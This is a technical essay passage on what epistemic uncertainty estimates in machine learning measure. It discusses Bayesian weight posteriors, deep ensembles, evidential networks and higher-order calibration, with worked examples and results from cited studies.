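Even an exact posterior over weights would be hard to interpret. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by two weights, so that *y* = *a* × *b* × *x*, and *y* is always 6*x* in the training data. Enough data will determine that *ab* = 6. But *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 fit exactly as well as *a* = 1 and *b* = 6, or *a* = −2 and *b* = −3, and no further data will distinguish them. The posterior stays spread along the whole curve *ab* = 6, even though the prediction for *x* = 5 is 30 with no uncertainty.

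The prior also continues to affect the relative probability of the pairs. If the prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3, the pair (2, 3) starts out about 3.8 times as probable as (1, 6), because large weights are less probable under the prior. Both pairs give the data the same probability, so the ratio is still about 3.8 after a billion examples.

In *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Rügamer (2026) works out how this happens in networks with one layer of hidden units between input and output. Swapping any two hidden units, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes, so a network with five hidden units has 120 equivalent orderings. If the network has more units than the task needs, two units can also split one unit's contribution in any proportion, such as half each or 90 to 10. Under the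 usual prior, all these splits are equally likely. So even with unlimited data, the posterior concentrates on a continuous family of settings that all compute the same function, rather than on a single point or a list of points.

Rügamer tested this on data generated by a known network with five hidden units, using between 64 and 16,384 examples. As the number of examples increased, the Bayesian network's predictions converged on the true function, but the total variance of its weights stayed the same. The variance within any single ordering of the units vanished, so the remaining variance came entirely from swapping units. The proofs don't cover deeper networks, which have additional equivalences.

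The leftover uncertainty about *a* does not seem to be about the world, since (2, 3) and (1, 6) describe the same relationship between *x* and *y*. It does not seem to be about the network either, since anyone can print out a trained network's weights, and finding *a* = 2 there would not settle anything the posterior leaves open. The posterior is supposed to concern which weights are correct, and no fact makes one pair on the curve *ab* = 6 correct rather than another. This part of the uncertainty is not about anything, which is inconsistent both with the view that uncertainty is about the world and with the view that it is about the model itself.

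Defenders of the world-directed view can reply that uncertainty should never have been measured over the weights. The mutual information between the weights and the next label is unaffected by differences between weight settings that make the same predictions, and Rügamer agrees that working with functions instead of weights largely removes the problem. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* also warns against using the entropy of the weights, because many settings lead to the same prediction. A posterior over functions is clearly about how labels depend on pictures.

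The prior is harder to defend in this way. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, study what a vague prior over weights implies about functions, which is seldom obvious from the prior itself. Someone who chooses a bell curve for each weight unintentionally makes assumptions about how pictures relate to labels. The resulting posterior can still be about cats, but it may reflect assumptions about cats that nobody held.

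### Several networks in place of a posterior

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a simpler method. They trained several copies of a network, five by default, on the same data and averaged their forecasts. Each copy started from different random weights and saw the examples in a different order. Giving each copy its own random resample of the data, as is often done with ensembles, made the forecasts worse, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

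Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks. The ensembles' predictions matched or beat those of Monte Carlo dropout. They also became less certain on inputs from unfamiliar datasets, which the researchers used to test whether a network "knows what it knows".

Bayesians soon interpreted ensembles as a Bayesian method. Averaging the predictions of five trained networks involves the same arithmetic as averaging the predictions of five draws from a posterior, and Wilson and Izmailov argue that ensembles approximate the Bayesian average effectively. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, describe both approaches with one mathematical theory, though Rügamer cites their work for the criticism that an ensemble's distribution is not the true posterior.

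*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) makes the boldest claim, arguing that ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging. Empirical Bayes methods learn the prior from the data. If every possible prior is allowed, the priors that score best put all their probability on the network settings that fit the training data best. Those settings all fit equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged and the posterior is identical to the prior. An ensemble of best-fitting networks is then an exact posterior.

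The argument is valid, but it doesn't determine how much the ensemble's members should disagree. Five identical copies of one best-fitting network satisfy its conditions as well as five very different networks do, and the copies wouldn't disagree at all. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues say they aim only to establish the connection. Testing whether an ensemble disagrees by the right amount requires a problem where that amount is known.

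### When every member gives the same hedged answer

Young gives such a problem, a noisy version of the hospital example. In it, a drug's hidden type determines whether it tends to make children drowsy, but each child's reaction follows the type only 90% of the time. A program learns from thousands of earlier drugs, each with adult records and one child's reaction. It must then predict a child's reaction to a new drug from adult records, which contain no information about the type. The epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats, the same as for the trick coin.

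Training usually penalises a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A network that always answers 50% has a loss of 0.693. A network that answers 90% has a loss of 0.105 when the child does what it predicted and 2.303 when the child does the opposite. With no information about the type, it will be wrong half the time, so its average loss will be 1.204. The best forecast is therefore 50%, and every network that trains successfully learns to give it, whatever weights it started from.

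Young proves that under these conditions the disagreement among an ensemble's members goes to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty does not change. In the accompanying experiment, the disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.231 nats near the start of training to 0.00035 after 3,000 times as much training, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. The early disagreement came from the networks' random initial weights, so it was not even a rough estimate of the true value.

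In an ensemble that really sampled the posterior, half the members would answer 90% and half 10%. Each member would be a worse forecaster than the hedging network, but their average would be the same 50%, and their disagreement would be the correct 0.368 nats. Ordinary training removes this disagreement because it makes each member a good forecaster. Similarly, eight doctors may all put the odds that a drug works at fifty-fifty because they have read the same inconclusive trials, even if the drug does not act at random.

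The theorem applies to systems that train on many problems to handle new ones, which Young distinguishes from an ordinary deep ensemble that trains once on one dataset. But members of ordinary ensembles can also agree too much. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines networks that make predictions about linked items, such as connected points on a map. Independently trained members converged on very similar functions, and in classification tasks their disagreement rarely exceeded a tenth of its maximum. They still agreed when the inputs changed and their errors grew. On one dataset, a Gaussian process that reported much more epistemic uncertainty also made better probabilistic forecasts.

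### Disagreement left over from the starting weights

Young's second theorem covers the opposite case, in which many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly and the data don't determine which one training reaches. Suppose a program predicts a flat's monthly rent by multiplying its floor area by one weight and its number of balconies by another, then adding the results. No flat in the training data has a balcony. Training adjusts the weight for area, but the weight for balconies never affects the error, so it stays at its random starting value.

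Suppose an ensemble of such programs values a flat with one balcony. The programs give floor area the same weight, but their balcony weights differ by exactly as much as they did before training. If those starting weights had a standard deviation of £1, so do the valuations. With a standard deviation of £100, the ensemble would seem a hundred times more uncertain after training on the same flats.

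The same thing happens in any linear model with more weights than training examples, since the data always leave some directions free. If the true relationship is linear, the data have no noise and the starting weights have standard deviation *α*, the variance of the ensemble's predictions for a new input *x* is

*α*² ‖*Px*‖²

where *Px* is the part of *x* that lies in directions the training data left untouched. For the flat, *Px* is the balcony. A Bayesian whose prior for each weight has standard deviation *τ* would get *τ*² ‖*Px*‖², so the ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of (*α*/*τ*)². If a balcony could plausibly change the rent by about £50 either way, the first ensemble's variance is 2,500 times too small and the second's is four times too large. Young tested the formula with 60 weights, 20 examples and ensembles of 256 members. It predicted their variance with a typical error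 of 1.9%, and the ensembles matched the Bayesian answer only where *α* happened to equal *τ*.

A valuation spread of £1 therefore carries precise information about how the programmers set up the training run, much as a reading from a bathroom scale with a slack spring carries information about the spring. But the spread doesn't represent the training run, because nothing in the ensemble uses it to get information about the starting weights. It also doesn't represent what balconies might be worth, or how little information the ensemble has about them. The ensemble has equally little information about balconies whether its starting weights put the valuations £1 or £100 apart.

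For the linear model, Young slightly overstates the case in saying that the true epistemic uncertainty appears in neither formula for disagreement. If the Bayesian's prior is equally broad for every weight, the two variances differ only by a constant factor, so the ensemble ranks inputs in the right order. A flat with two balconies gets a larger spread than a flat with one, and a flat with none gets no spread. An engineer who wants to know which flat to survey next needs only the ranking. This may partly explain why ensembles do well in practice, where, according to Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, they typically outperform Bayesian neural networks. The size of the spread matters when a program compares it with something else, for example if it sends every flat with a spread above £20 to a human valuer.

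### How to make the members posterior samples

Young's theorem also suggests a remedy, because the ensemble was right when its starting weights had the same spread as the prior. Osband and colleagues had already proved a more general result for linear models with Gaussian noise. Each member needs its own random draw of weights from the prior and its own copy of the labels, with fresh noise added to match the size of the noise in the data. Training then fits the noisy labels while penalising distance from the member's prior draw. With the right penalty, each trained member is an exact sample from the posterior.

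The valley program shows how the randomness adds up. Its prior had a standard deviation of 4 degrees and its thermometer an error of 1 degree, so the variances are 16 and 1. At the thermometer, each member's answer is 16/17 of its noisy copy of the reading plus 1/17 of its draw from the prior. The variance across members is

(16/17)² × 1 + (1/17)² × 16 = 0.94

which is the same as Bayes' rule gives, for a standard deviation of just under 1 degree. Without the added noise and the separate prior draws, all the members would give the same answer.

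The result is no longer exact for deep networks. Osband and colleagues instead give each ensemble member a second network with fixed random weights, and train the first network so that the sum of the two fits the data. The members' sums agree where there is plenty of data and differ elsewhere because their fixed networks differ.

Osband and colleagues designed this method for agents that learn by trial and error. If such an agent has never found a reward, the members of an ordinary ensemble may all learn to predict zero reward everywhere, even in places the agent has never visited. Their agreement gives the agent no reason to explore. The fixed networks preserve some disagreement about unvisited places, and in the group's experiments, agents with these networks explored far better.

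So the disagreement in this method reflects both the data and a prior that someone chose. In an ordinary deep ensemble, the disagreement comes from starting weights that are chosen to make training run smoothly. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that later methods, which convert an ensemble's predictions into a richer kind of uncertainty estimate, still depend on disagreement from the starting weights.

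### What other data would have changed

The members of a deep ensemble all train on the same dataset, so their disagreement doesn't measure how the predictions would have differed with another sample. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that this makes the usual estimates of epistemic uncertainty "fundamentally incomplete". They generated 20 datasets from a known curve with known noise and trained ten networks on each, with different starting weights. They used the variance across all 200 networks as a reference because it included variation from both the choice of data and the training run. They compared it with the epistemic variance that common methods estimate from a single dataset.

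| Method | Variance with 100 examples | Variance with 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Ensemble trained on resampled data | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

With 100 examples, the deep ensemble's estimate was about a sixth of the reference variance. The last two rows show Bayesian methods. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo takes many draws from the posterior, while the Laplace approximation puts a bell curve around a single trained set of weights. With 100 examples, their estimates were 50 to 100 times too high. Jiménez and colleagues attribute such high values to a failure to learn the curve rather than to better estimation of the variance.

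All of these methods also miss bias, meaning errors that the networks share. The curve in the experiment rises and falls rapidly at one end, where there is almost no noise. The ensemble's members smoothed over these wiggles in much the same way, so they agreed on wrong predictions. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) warns of the same problem in networks used in place of slow engineering simulations.

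The shared error ends up in the aleatoric estimate. Each member predicts both the average outcome and the variance around it, and it learns the variance from how far the outcomes fall from its predicted average. The variance it learns is therefore the true noise variance plus the square of its error. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the predicted average is off by 2, the predicted variance will be 1 + 4 = 5, and 4 of that 5 comes from the member's error.

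Jain and Bates (2025) are more favourable to ensembles in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. They agree that an ensemble captures only the variation due to training. But when they trained ensembles on many randomly reweighted versions of a dataset, that variation accounted for most of the epistemic uncertainty. They also prove that with enough data, retraining on reweighted datasets gives the mutual information that a Bayesian would calculate.

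These findings can be reconciled because Jain and Bates reweight one dataset and measure how much the predictions vary, whereas Jiménez and colleagues draw new datasets from the source. In the table, an ensemble trained on resampled data does no better than an ordinary one, and both fall far short of the reference. A resample can't contain anything that the original sample missed. Jain and Bates's proof also assumes that enough data would determine the weights, which Rügamer shows is false for networks with more units than necessary.

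The reference variance itself is closer to being about the learner than anything else in this literature, because it measures how much a program's answer would change if the program had trained on other data. But it doesn't measure ignorance either, since a program can be ignorant and still give the same answer whatever data it trains on. A program that answers 50% to every question has a reference variance of zero, and so do Young's fully trained networks, which all give a hedged answer about the new drug however many adult records they train on.

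### Who compares the members

Disagreement does measure exactly how much averaging the members' forecasts improves the score. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of ensembles that forecast El Niño, measures disagreement by the variance of the members' probabilities. This variance equals the members' average Brier score minus the Brier score of the averaged forecast. The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Suppose one member gives rain a 90% chance and another 10%. If it rains, their scores are 0.01 and 0.81, for an average of 0.41. The averaged forecast of 50% scores 0.25, which is better by 0.16. If it stays dry, the two members' scores swap and the gain is the same. The variance of 0.9 and 0.1 is also 0.16.

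The equality follows from algebra, so it holds whatever the weather does. The disagreement is therefore a definite fact about the ensemble, and someone who calculates it correctly can't be wrong about it. It is a measurement of the ensemble, like its number of members, rather than an opinion the ensemble has about itself.

No single network in the ensemble measures this disagreement. Each network predicts the chance of rain from the day's conditions, without access to the other networks' answers. With many ensembles, only an engineer compares those answers. Similarly, before jurors confer, each has a view about the defendant, but someone has to count the votes to know that they are split seven to five.

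Some systems use an ensemble without measuring how much its members disagree. Osband and colleagues' agent picks one member at random at the start of each attempt at a task and uses it to choose actions until the end. The agent's behavior therefore varies from one attempt to the next only where the members disagree, which leads it to explore what it has not yet learned. Because no part of the agent calculates the disagreement or responds to it as such, this falls short even of procedural monitoring.

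A program can also do the counting itself and act on the result. As with the hospital's orders for records, what the number should measure depends on its use. If the program uses the disagreement among Young's eight networks to decide when to request a child's record, 0.00035 is far too low, and the program will never request one. If it uses the same number to decide whether it can delete seven of the networks to save memory, 0.00035 is correct, because the networks really are interchangeable. The number is then accurate about the program itself, even though the program still lacks information about the drug.

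## What evidential networks measure

An evidential network is a single network that outputs both a prediction and a figure for how much evidence supports it, whereas an ensemble has separate members to compare. Of all the methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, it looks the most like self-report. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) asked whether a network trained on handwritten digits could answer "I do not know" when given a picture of a cat, and designed a network to do so.

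### Evidence as a count

An ordinary classifier converts its raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. Sensoy and colleagues instead treat the output for each class *k* as an amount of evidence, *e*ₖ, which can't be negative. With *K* classes, the rest is arithmetic:

αₖ = *e*ₖ + 1, *S* = α₁ + … + α*ₖ*, forecast for class *k* = αₖ / *S*, uncertainty = *K* / *S*

where *S* adds up the αs of all *K* classes. The αs are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to spread belief over sets of probabilities, so the network's output is a second-order prediction. With three classes, it works like this:

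| Evidence for cat, dog, fox | α | Forecast | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1 |
| 7, 1, 1 | 8, 2, 2 | 67%, 17%, 17% | 0.25 |
| 79, 19, 19 | 80, 20, 20 | 67%, 17%, 17% | 0.025 |

The last two rows have the same forecast but very different amounts of evidence.

The formulas come from counting. Suppose someone draws counters from a bag of red, green and blue ones, putting each back, and starts out thinking that every mixture of colours is equally likely. After 7 reds, 1 green and 1 blue, Bayes' rule gives the Dirichlet distribution with parameters 8, 2 and 2. The evidence of 7, 1 and 1 is a tally of real draws. A network given a new picture has no such tally, because it was never given a label for that picture, so it has to produce a substitute number for each class. Sensoy and colleagues define this number as the "amount of support collected from data"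 for the class, but whether that description is accurate depends on how the network learns to produce the number.

In an encouraging early test, Sensoy and colleagues gradually rotated a handwritten 1. An ordinary network classified it as a 2 at 60 to 100 degrees and as a 5 at 110 to 130 degrees, with high probability each time. The evidential network's uncertainty rose after about 50 degrees.

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, extended the idea to predictions of quantities such as temperature. They assume that outcomes follow a bell curve whose mean and variance are both unknown. The network has four outputs, γ, ν, α and β (this α is a single number, unrelated to the ones above), which define a distribution over that mean and variance:

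prediction = γ, aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1), epistemic variance = β / (ν(α − 1))

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, just as the variance of an average of ν readings is the variance of a single reading divided by ν. Amini and colleagues therefore interpret ν as a number of "virtual observations". If γ = 12 degrees, α = 3, β = 8 and ν = 4, the aleatoric variance is 4 and the epistemic variance is 1.

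On nine standard datasets, this method's probabilistic forecasts matched or beat those of dropout and of five-member ensembles, usually while taking about a quarter as long. Young notes that the formula is built so that epistemic uncertainty falls as data accumulate. But this happens only if ν grows with the data, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

### One label for each picture

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) argues that the usual training does not push a network to output the right amount of evidence. A network can learn first-order probabilities from one label per picture by pooling the labels of similar pictures. To learn second-order predictions the same way, it would need a sample of different probabilities for each picture. Bengs and colleagues say that such data "cannot exist even in principle",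 because a picture's true label probabilities are fixed. Several labels for the same picture would give more information than one, but ordinary datasets seldom contain them.

Training therefore has to score a second-order prediction against one label, which is usually done in one of two ways. Amini and colleagues average the second-order prediction into a single forecast and score that. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proves that with this method many second-order predictions get identical scores, both in classification and in this kind of regression. Evidence of 7, 1 and 1 scores the same as 79, 19 and 19 whatever the picture shows, because both give a 67% chance of a cat. In the temperature example, changing ν from 4 to 100 and β from 8 to 9.9 raises the aleatoric variance from 4 to 4.95 and lowers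 the epistemic variance from 1 to 0.05, but the averaged forecast and its score stay the same. The good forecasts on the nine datasets are therefore weak evidence that the network divides its uncertainty correctly.

Sensoy and colleagues score each possible forecast separately and average the scores, which distinguishes between these predictions but favours the wrong ones. Their squared-error loss is the error of the averaged forecast plus the sum over classes of

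*p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ) / (*S* + 1)

where *p*ₖ is the forecast for class *k*. This extra term is 0.038 for evidence of 7, 1 and 1, and 0.004 for evidence of 79, 19 and 19. Since the forecasts are the same, the larger claim of evidence always has the lower loss. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) finds that a similar correction for variance separates the two ways of scoring for smooth losses in general.

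Bengs and colleagues prove that without regularization, the second-order prediction that minimizes the training loss has no spread, however little data there is. After 7 heads in 10 coin tosses, it puts all its weight on a 70% chance of heads, though a Bayesian would still be quite unsure of the coin's bias.

### Who sets the amount of evidence

Engineers prevent this collapse with a regulariser, which penalises the network for reporting evidence. They choose the strength of the penalty, λ, and the amount of evidence the network reports depends on that choice. Similarly, if a firm pays surveyors for accurate valuations and charges them a fee for each past sale they say they have studied, but never checks these claims, the number of sales they report will depend on the fee.

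Sensoy and colleagues raise λ from 0 to 1 during the first ten passes through the training data. Amini and colleagues say that setting λ to zero produces overconfidence and setting it too high inflates uncertainty. Their penalty multiplies the amount of evidence by the size of the error. Outcomes that vary a lot at random produce large errors even where data are plentiful, so the penalty reduces the evidence there too.

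Bengs and colleagues simulated tosses of a fair coin and found the second-order prediction that minimised the penalised loss. The entropy of that prediction, averaged over ten runs, depended heavily on λ. The figures below give the entropy in bits, with 10.0 representing complete ignorance.

| λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
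| 1 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 10 had the same effect as throwing away 99% of the tosses. Still, the simulation makes the method look better than the argument behind it does. For every penalty in the table, uncertainty falls as tosses accumulate, as expected if the penalty is applied once to the whole dataset. But as Bengs and colleagues themselves point out, evidential networks apply the penalty to every training example, so the total penalty grows in proportion to the number of examples.

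Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, work out the consequence. They also find an error in Bengs and colleagues' proofs, which take the entropy of a prediction with no spread to be zero when it is minus infinity. The basic argument about averaging scores doesn't need that step, and Shen and colleagues reach an even starker conclusion about the penalised loss. For several common versions of the method, a flexible enough network with unlimited data learns to output

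αₖ = 1 + (true probability of class *k*) / λ

The true probabilities add up to 1, so the total evidence is 1/λ for every picture of the kind the network trained on. With three classes, setting λ to 1/9 gives a total of 9 and an uncertainty of 0.25, while setting it to 1/117 gives an uncertainty of 0.025. Shen and colleagues show that the squared-error version by Sensoy and colleagues also has a fixed target, though without such a simple formula.

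People still set this number by hand. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty methods, gives a final λ of 1 for the CIFAR-10 image dataset and 0.01 for ImageNet. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) applies evidential regression to particle collisions with a default λ of 0.01. It also tries replacing the penalty with a fixed ratio between α and ν.

### Checking the evidence against the data

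Shen and colleagues tested their prediction on real images by training evidential networks on datasets of different sizes. Accuracy on new images improved as the training sets grew, but the average epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. The aleatoric estimate, which should depend only on the images and their labels, changed with λ.

Jürgens and colleagues asked instead how far a network's second-order prediction was from a suitable reference. They invented a problem in which the chance of a positive label rises from 50% to 90% and falls back to 50% across the range of the training data. To get this reference, they trained ordinary networks on 100 freshly drawn datasets and recorded how much the predictions varied. They then trained evidential networks of the same design on a single dataset of 100, 500 or 1,000 examples.

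Without a penalty, the networks that averaged the scores gave ranges with almost no width. A penalty widened the ranges, but they still did not match the reference, especially where there were no training examples. None of six values of λ between 0 and 0.5 produced a close match. Jürgens and colleagues explain this by comparing the penalty to a budget, because λ fixes the total uncertainty over the training examples whether or not that total is appropriate.

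They also trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the random starting weights. When the training loss was the score of the averaged forecast, without a penalty, the evidence varied widely from one network to the next. When the loss was the average of the individual forecasts' scores, the evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.

Like the reference that Jiménez and colleagues used, this reference can miss ignorance that doesn't change a network's answer, and Jürgens and colleagues don't regard it as the one true epistemic uncertainty. But the variation among the 40 networks counts against the method even without a reference, because the networks had the same design and the same data and so should have had about the same amount of evidence.

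*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a check that works on real data, where unlimited new samples aren't available. The check groups inputs that receive the same second-order prediction and compares their averaged forecast with how often the outcome occurs. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, because two inputs with the same averaged forecast but different spreads go into different groups. However, it would not detect the problem with λ. Multiplying all of a network's αs by ten would leave its groups and averaged forecasts unchanged, so a network that passed before would still pass.

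### What the defenders claim

The main practical defence of evidential networks is that they are good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, such as a photograph of a house number given to a network that learned to recognise animals and vehicles. Their critics largely agree. Jürgens and colleagues point out that this task needs only a ranking, in which unfamiliar inputs get less evidence than familiar ones.

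Shen and colleagues think the networks are best understood as detectors of this kind. Another type of detector is a classifier trained so that its exponentiated raw outputs have a large sum for familiar inputs and a small one for unfamiliar inputs. Evidential training does nearly the same thing. When Shen and colleagues varied λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, smaller values always gave better detection. If λ represented a reasonable degree of caution, we would expect an intermediate value to do best. The result makes more sense if the aim is to make the evidence for familiar inputs as large as possible.

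*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) accepts the theoretical criticism but defends the method as a useful heuristic. Its model is meant to infer from people's clicks how relevant each search result is. A result near the bottom of the page may get few clicks because it is irrelevant or because few people look that far down, and both explanations can fit the data equally well. A reward for spreading belief encourages the model to keep both explanations, and stopping training early helps prevent it from settling on one. This is a sensible use of the reward, but the choice of when to stop also affects the amount of uncertainty.

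Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) offer a more ambitious defence in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*. They interpret evidential training as a form of Bayesian updating in which each label counts as 1/λ observations, which can be more or less than one. When λ is 1/9, for example, each label counts as nine observations. They also accept that the resulting uncertainty does not fall to zero with unlimited data. They attribute this to the method's use of a single setting of the weights, which leaves out uncertainty about the weights, and they call what remains "distributional" uncertainty. This interpretation gives the uncertainty a coherent meaning, but abandons the claim that it measures how much the network has yet to learn from data.

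Shen and colleagues propose keeping the evidential output but changing what the network learns from. They train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. In their tests, this method was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images and at identifying its own misclassifications, and its epistemic uncertainty fell as the amount of data grew. However, it takes more computation to train, and it misses any uncertainty that the original networks' disagreement doesn't capture.

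### What calling an output "evidence" changes

*Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (2021) describes Amini and colleagues' method as "changing the interpretation" of a network's parameters, with four output neurons in place of one. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* includes the ordinary classifier in its evidential framework. Neither the extra outputs nor the new interpretation ties a network's output to the amount of data behind a prediction. Only training could do that, and the usual training optimizes for good forecasts and penalizes evidence by an amount the engineer sets.

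If an evidential network's total tracked the amount of data, it would be a better candidate for self-directed content than an ensemble's disagreement. Someone who has drawn nine counters from a bag has a belief about the colours in the bag, but the figure nine describes their own past observations. It would be wrong if they had drawn only five, even if their belief about the colours were accurate. An evidential network's total of 9 for a familiar picture would still be 9 with a smaller training set, so it wouldn't be wrong in this way. The total carries information about λ rather than about the amount of data.

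For unfamiliar pictures, the amount of evidence an evidential network outputs carries information about how a picture compares with the training data, and what that amount represents may depend on what it is used for. Suppose a post office trains an evidential network on handwritten digits but accidentally leaves out all the sevens, and the network outputs very little evidence when shown a seven. If the sorting machine uses the output to reject marks that aren't digits, the low figure is a mistake about the mark on the envelope. If the machine uses it to pick out marks unlike those in its training data, the same figure is correct, and it is partly about the machine's own history.

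## What would make an epistemic uncertainty estimate correct

The meaning of the post office's low figure may have depended on how the sorting machine used it. A more general way to determine what an estimate is about is to ask what would make it true or false. The usual standard for a first-order prediction is calibration, and researchers have only recently worked out a comparable one for epistemic uncertainty.

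### One forecast and two piles of X-rays

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, imagine a program that looks at an X-ray and predicts whether the bone needs a cast. Suppose its forecast is 50% for a group of scans. The scans may all be ambiguous, so that doctors would split evenly over each one. Or every doctor would say yes to half of the scans and no to the other half, and the program can't tell the halves apart. The program's uncertainty is entirely aleatoric in the first case and entirely epistemic in the second.

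An ordinary calibration check collects one doctor's opinion on each scan. For either pile, it would find that half the opinions are "cast", however many scans it included. The program could attribute its uncertainty to the wrong source for both piles and still pass, because ordinary calibration tests only total uncertainty. Single labels left the evidential networks' evidence undetermined for the same reason.

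A second, independent opinion on each scan separates the two cases:

| First and second opinion | All scans ambiguous | Half clearly yes, half clearly no |
|---|---|---|
| No, no | 25% | 50% |
| No, yes | 25% | 0 |
| Yes, no | 25% | 0 |
| Yes, yes | 25% | 50% |

Two opinions can't show that a particular scan is clear, since two doctors may agree by luck. But the rate of agreement across the whole pile is informative. If *p* is the chance that a doctor says "cast" for a given scan, two independent doctors both say it with probability *p*². Averaging over the pile gives

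variance of *p* = P(both say "cast") − P(one says "cast")²

The variance is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the ambiguous pile and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the mixed one. For the trick coins, two tosses of the same coin both land heads 41% of the time, so the variance is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16.

The opinions have to be independent. If someone makes pairs by copying each label, every pair agrees, so ambiguous scans look like a mixture of clear ones. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia et al., 2025) proves that a model trained on such pairs recovers only the total uncertainty. A second doctor who has read the first doctor's notes would cause a milder version of the same problem. The paper also extends the use of pairs from labels to measured quantities, where pairs are often easier to get because experimental scientists commonly repeat measurements.

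### Letting a model peek at an answer

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, had already built a training method around such pairs. Their model learns to predict two experts' answers to the same question, and it sees the first answer before it predicts the second. A student who doesn't know an answer can improve a guess by looking at a neighbour's paper, but a student who knows it gains nothing. So the more the first answer changes the model's prediction of the second, the more the model had left to learn. For an answer *y*, the epistemic variance is

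P(first is *y*) × [P(second is *y*, given that the first is *y*) − P(first is *y*)]

For the trick coin this is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, the same figure as before. Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model's predictions of pairs are calibrated in the ordinary sense, the variances calculated from them are also correct.

One test of the method used a small language model trained to make true statements about the digits of pi, such as "That's an even number" or "Sure, that's six". Even when the model has learned a digit, it gives each statement a low probability because many others are also true. Showing the model one true statement before it predicts another helps distinguish this variety from ignorance. If the model has learned the digit, seeing the first statement should make almost no difference to its prediction. For the 2,506th digit, which it had not learned, the probability of "Sure,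 that's six" rose from 0.8% to 3.2% after the model saw that same sentence as the first answer.

When people use the finished model, no expert's answer is available, so the program inserts the model's own guess in its place. The model then estimates what a second expert would say if the first had said "six", so its estimate is about experts and digits rather than about itself. The method works only because the model treats the guess as an expert's. If the model identified the guess as its own, there would be no reason for its prediction about pi to change.

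### Matching the whole mixture

Ahdritz and colleagues generalise the idea from pairs to any number of labels. Suppose a predictor *f* gives a second-order prediction for each input *x*, and let [*x*] be the group of all inputs that get the same prediction as *x*. Each input in the group has its own true distribution of labels. The predictor is higher-order calibrated if, for every group, the mixture of distributions it predicts matches the mixture of true distributions in the group. It should predict equal odds on "100% cast" and "0% cast" for the mixed pile of X-rays, and put all its weight on "50% cast" for the ambiguous pile.

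If a predictor meets this condition, both parts of the entropy split have a definite meaning:

aleatoric estimate for *x* = average entropy of the true distributions in [*x*]

epistemic estimate for *x* = average divergence of the true distributions in [*x*] from their mean

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The theorem assumes nothing about how the data arise. The converse also holds if the aleatoric estimates are right for every concave measure of spread. Being right for entropy alone is not enough, because if every scan were clear, a program that was always certain and always wrong would still correctly estimate the aleatoric uncertainty as zero.

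Nobody can observe a scan's true distribution directly, so in practice researchers estimate it from a tally of *k* labels. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that this adds an error of at most the number of possible labels divided by 2√*k*. For a yes-or-no question and 100 labels per scan, that is 0.1, on a scale where the greatest possible distance is 2. Some measures of uncertainty can be estimated with far fewer labels. If *p* is the probability of a yes and aleatoric uncertainty is measured by 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome, two labels per scan are enough, because the average over a group of scans is twice the share whose two labels disagree.

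### Pictures that people disagree about

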